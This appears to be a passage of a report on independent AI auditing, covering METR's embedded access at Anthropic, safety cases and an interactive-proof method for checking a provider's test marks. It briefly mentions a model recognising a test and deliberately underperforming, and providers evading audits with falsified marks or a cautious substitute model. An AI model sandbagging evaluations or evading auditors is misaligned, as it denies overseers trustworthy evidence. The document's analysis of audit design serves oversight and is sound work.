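An evaluator can have one of these without the others. Anthropic gave METR internal materials, written answers and interviews with staff for the *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). For the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to internal models, including their raw reasoning, the working text a model produces before its answer.

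Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had started giving a METR team access much like an employee's. Six METR staff now work in Anthropic's offices with company equipment, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic cannot veto their findings, but it can require redactions in categories agreed beforehand, and it decides what falls into those categories.

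*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) makes the best-known case for deeper access. An auditor with a model's weights can calculate which changes to a prompt are most likely to break its safeguards, where an outsider has to guess. The auditor can also retrain a copy to see whether the model still has a dangerous ability that it normally refuses to use. With documents about the training data and the company's own tests, the auditor can look for faults where they are most likely.

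The strongest reply is that outside testing is cheap, independent and possible without the provider's consent. GAO needed only ordinary accounts to get attack plans from four chatbots, and none of the companies could have stopped it from reporting the results. Companies also overlook problems. According to the same blog post, the August report disclosed an eleven-month gap in one of Anthropic's safety classifiers that the company had not noticed earlier. A reviewer reading the company's records during those months might not have found it either.

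The main weakness of METR's arrangement is that it depends on Anthropic's consent. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR has too few staff, close social ties to AI companies, and no authority that Anthropic cannot revoke. Anthropic compares embedded evaluators to the examiners who work inside banks, but those examiners answer to a public authority. METR called one argument inadequate and said that a warning threshold might have been crossed, which is some evidence that it is willing to criticise Anthropic. These findings do not show what would happen if METR found something that threatened a major release. A regulator with the legal power to demand access, as the European Commission now has, does not need a company's consent, but it still needs people who know what to look for.

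Casper and colleagues are right about claims concerning hidden abilities, internal use or the quality of a company's procedures, but prompts sent through ordinary accounts are more direct evidence of a public product's failure rate. Agents also need to be tested as complete products, because a weaker model with better software around it could outperform a stronger one, a point EconoTimes attributes to Irene Solaiman of Hugging Face.

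### Where a test result fits in a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. It breaks the conclusion into premises that a critic can attack separately. Anthropic's eight claims work in much the same way.

Suppose a provider claims that, over the next three months, fewer than one in 1,000 of its chatbot's answers to adults about painkillers will recommend more than the maximum dose. A regulator has just tested 3,000 prompts and found no failures. The provider's case might look like this:

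| Premise | Main evidence |
|---|---|
| Fewer than one in 1,000 answers to prompts like these recommend an overdose | The regulator's test |
| The test prompts resemble what adults ask | Usage records |
| The graders recognised overdoses | A pharmacist's check of a random sample |
| The chatbot answers the public as it answered the regulator | Covert accounts and logged conversations |
| The provider will not make the chatbot less safe during the three months | Plans for updates and a procedure for retesting |

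The test result supports only the first of the five premises. If an assessor is 95% sure of each premise, the chance that at least one is false could be as high as 25%, so the assessor can be only 75% sure that all five hold. A much larger test might make the first premise almost certain, but that would raise that confidence only to 80%. The regulator would do better to spend the money on the premise with the weakest evidence.

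Even if every premise holds, someone still has to decide whether one in 1,000 is safe enough.

The same regulator could contribute much less to Anthropic's case about misalignment. By prompting Claude, it might find that the model lacks some ability, though a model could recognise the test and deliberately underperform. It could not learn from prompts whether safeguards inside the company work.

### Checking a provider's own large test

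A regulator can also make the provider do most of the testing, then check a small part of it itself. Couteau, Melissaris and Paris (2026), in *Interactive Proofs of Proximity for Model Evaluation*, calculate that the provider has to evaluate about 1/*g*² answers and the regulator about 1/*g*, where *g* is the gap between the failure rate the regulator will accept and the rate it needs to catch.

The simplest version has three steps:

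1. The auditor draws a random set of about 1/*g*² prompts and sends them to the provider.
2. The provider runs them all and returns a mark for each answer, acceptable or not.
3. The auditor compares the average with the provider's claim, then picks about 1/*g* of the prompts at random and evaluates those answers itself.

The provider must commit to all its marks before it learns which ones the auditor will check. Otherwise it could lie about only the marks that won't be checked.

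Suppose the provider claims a failure rate of 1% and the auditor wants to catch a rate of 2%, so *g* is one percentage point. The provider evaluates 10,000 answers and the auditor checks about 100. If 200 of the answers are bad but the provider reports only 100, it has falsified one mark in every hundred. The auditor's 100 checks would then find at least one false mark 63% of the time, and 300 checks would find one 95% of the time. (The formulas leave out constant factors like this three.)

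How much work this saves depends on the failure rate. An auditor working alone would need about 1,550 answers to tell a 1% failure rate from 2%, with a 5% risk of error in each direction, so checking 300 saves about four-fifths of the work. To tell 30% from 31%, the auditor would need about 23,000 answers alone, but 300 checks would still be enough to catch a provider that misreported by one percentage point. If the provider claims no failures and the auditor wants to rule out a rate of 0.1%, however, the auditor needs about 3,000 checks, the same number of clean answers it would need without the provider's help. The method is most useful for fairly common faults, such as wrong answers or unequal treatment of two groups, and helps little with the rare disasters that are hardest to test for.

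The auditor also has to obtain all the prompts, even though it checks only a few of the answers. Couteau and colleagues prove that the auditor generally cannot avoid this when the prompts come from real use and the failure rate is not close to 0% or 100%. If a program generates the prompts from random numbers, the auditor needs to generate only the prompts it checks. Both sides can start from a number that neither controls, such as a lottery result. But generated prompts may be a poor match for what people ask.

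Disagreement between graders is a bigger problem. If the provider's and the auditor's graders disagree on a share *κ* of the answers, the usable gap shrinks from *g* to *g* − 2*κ*. With a gap of one percentage point, disagreement on 0.25% of answers raises the number of evaluations the provider needs from about 10,000 to 40,000 and the number the auditor needs from about 100 to 400, and disagreement on 0.5% removes the guarantee. People judging dangerous advice will seldom agree that closely, so a regulator may have to settle for detecting gaps of several percentage points.

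A chatbot's randomness has a similar effect. If the auditor repeats a prompt, even an honest provider may return a different answer. Grading the provider's stored answers avoids this, but then the auditor has to trust that the live model wrote them. The auditor and provider could instead fix the random numbers that the model uses to choose its words.

The proof also assumes that the prompts are independent draws from the use that the claim describes, that the provider does not change the model during the process, and that the auditor is testing the model that the public gets. Covert accounts can help to check the last assumption. If the provider supplied a specially cautious copy for the whole exercise, every answer could be marked honestly and every check could succeed even though the public was using a different model.
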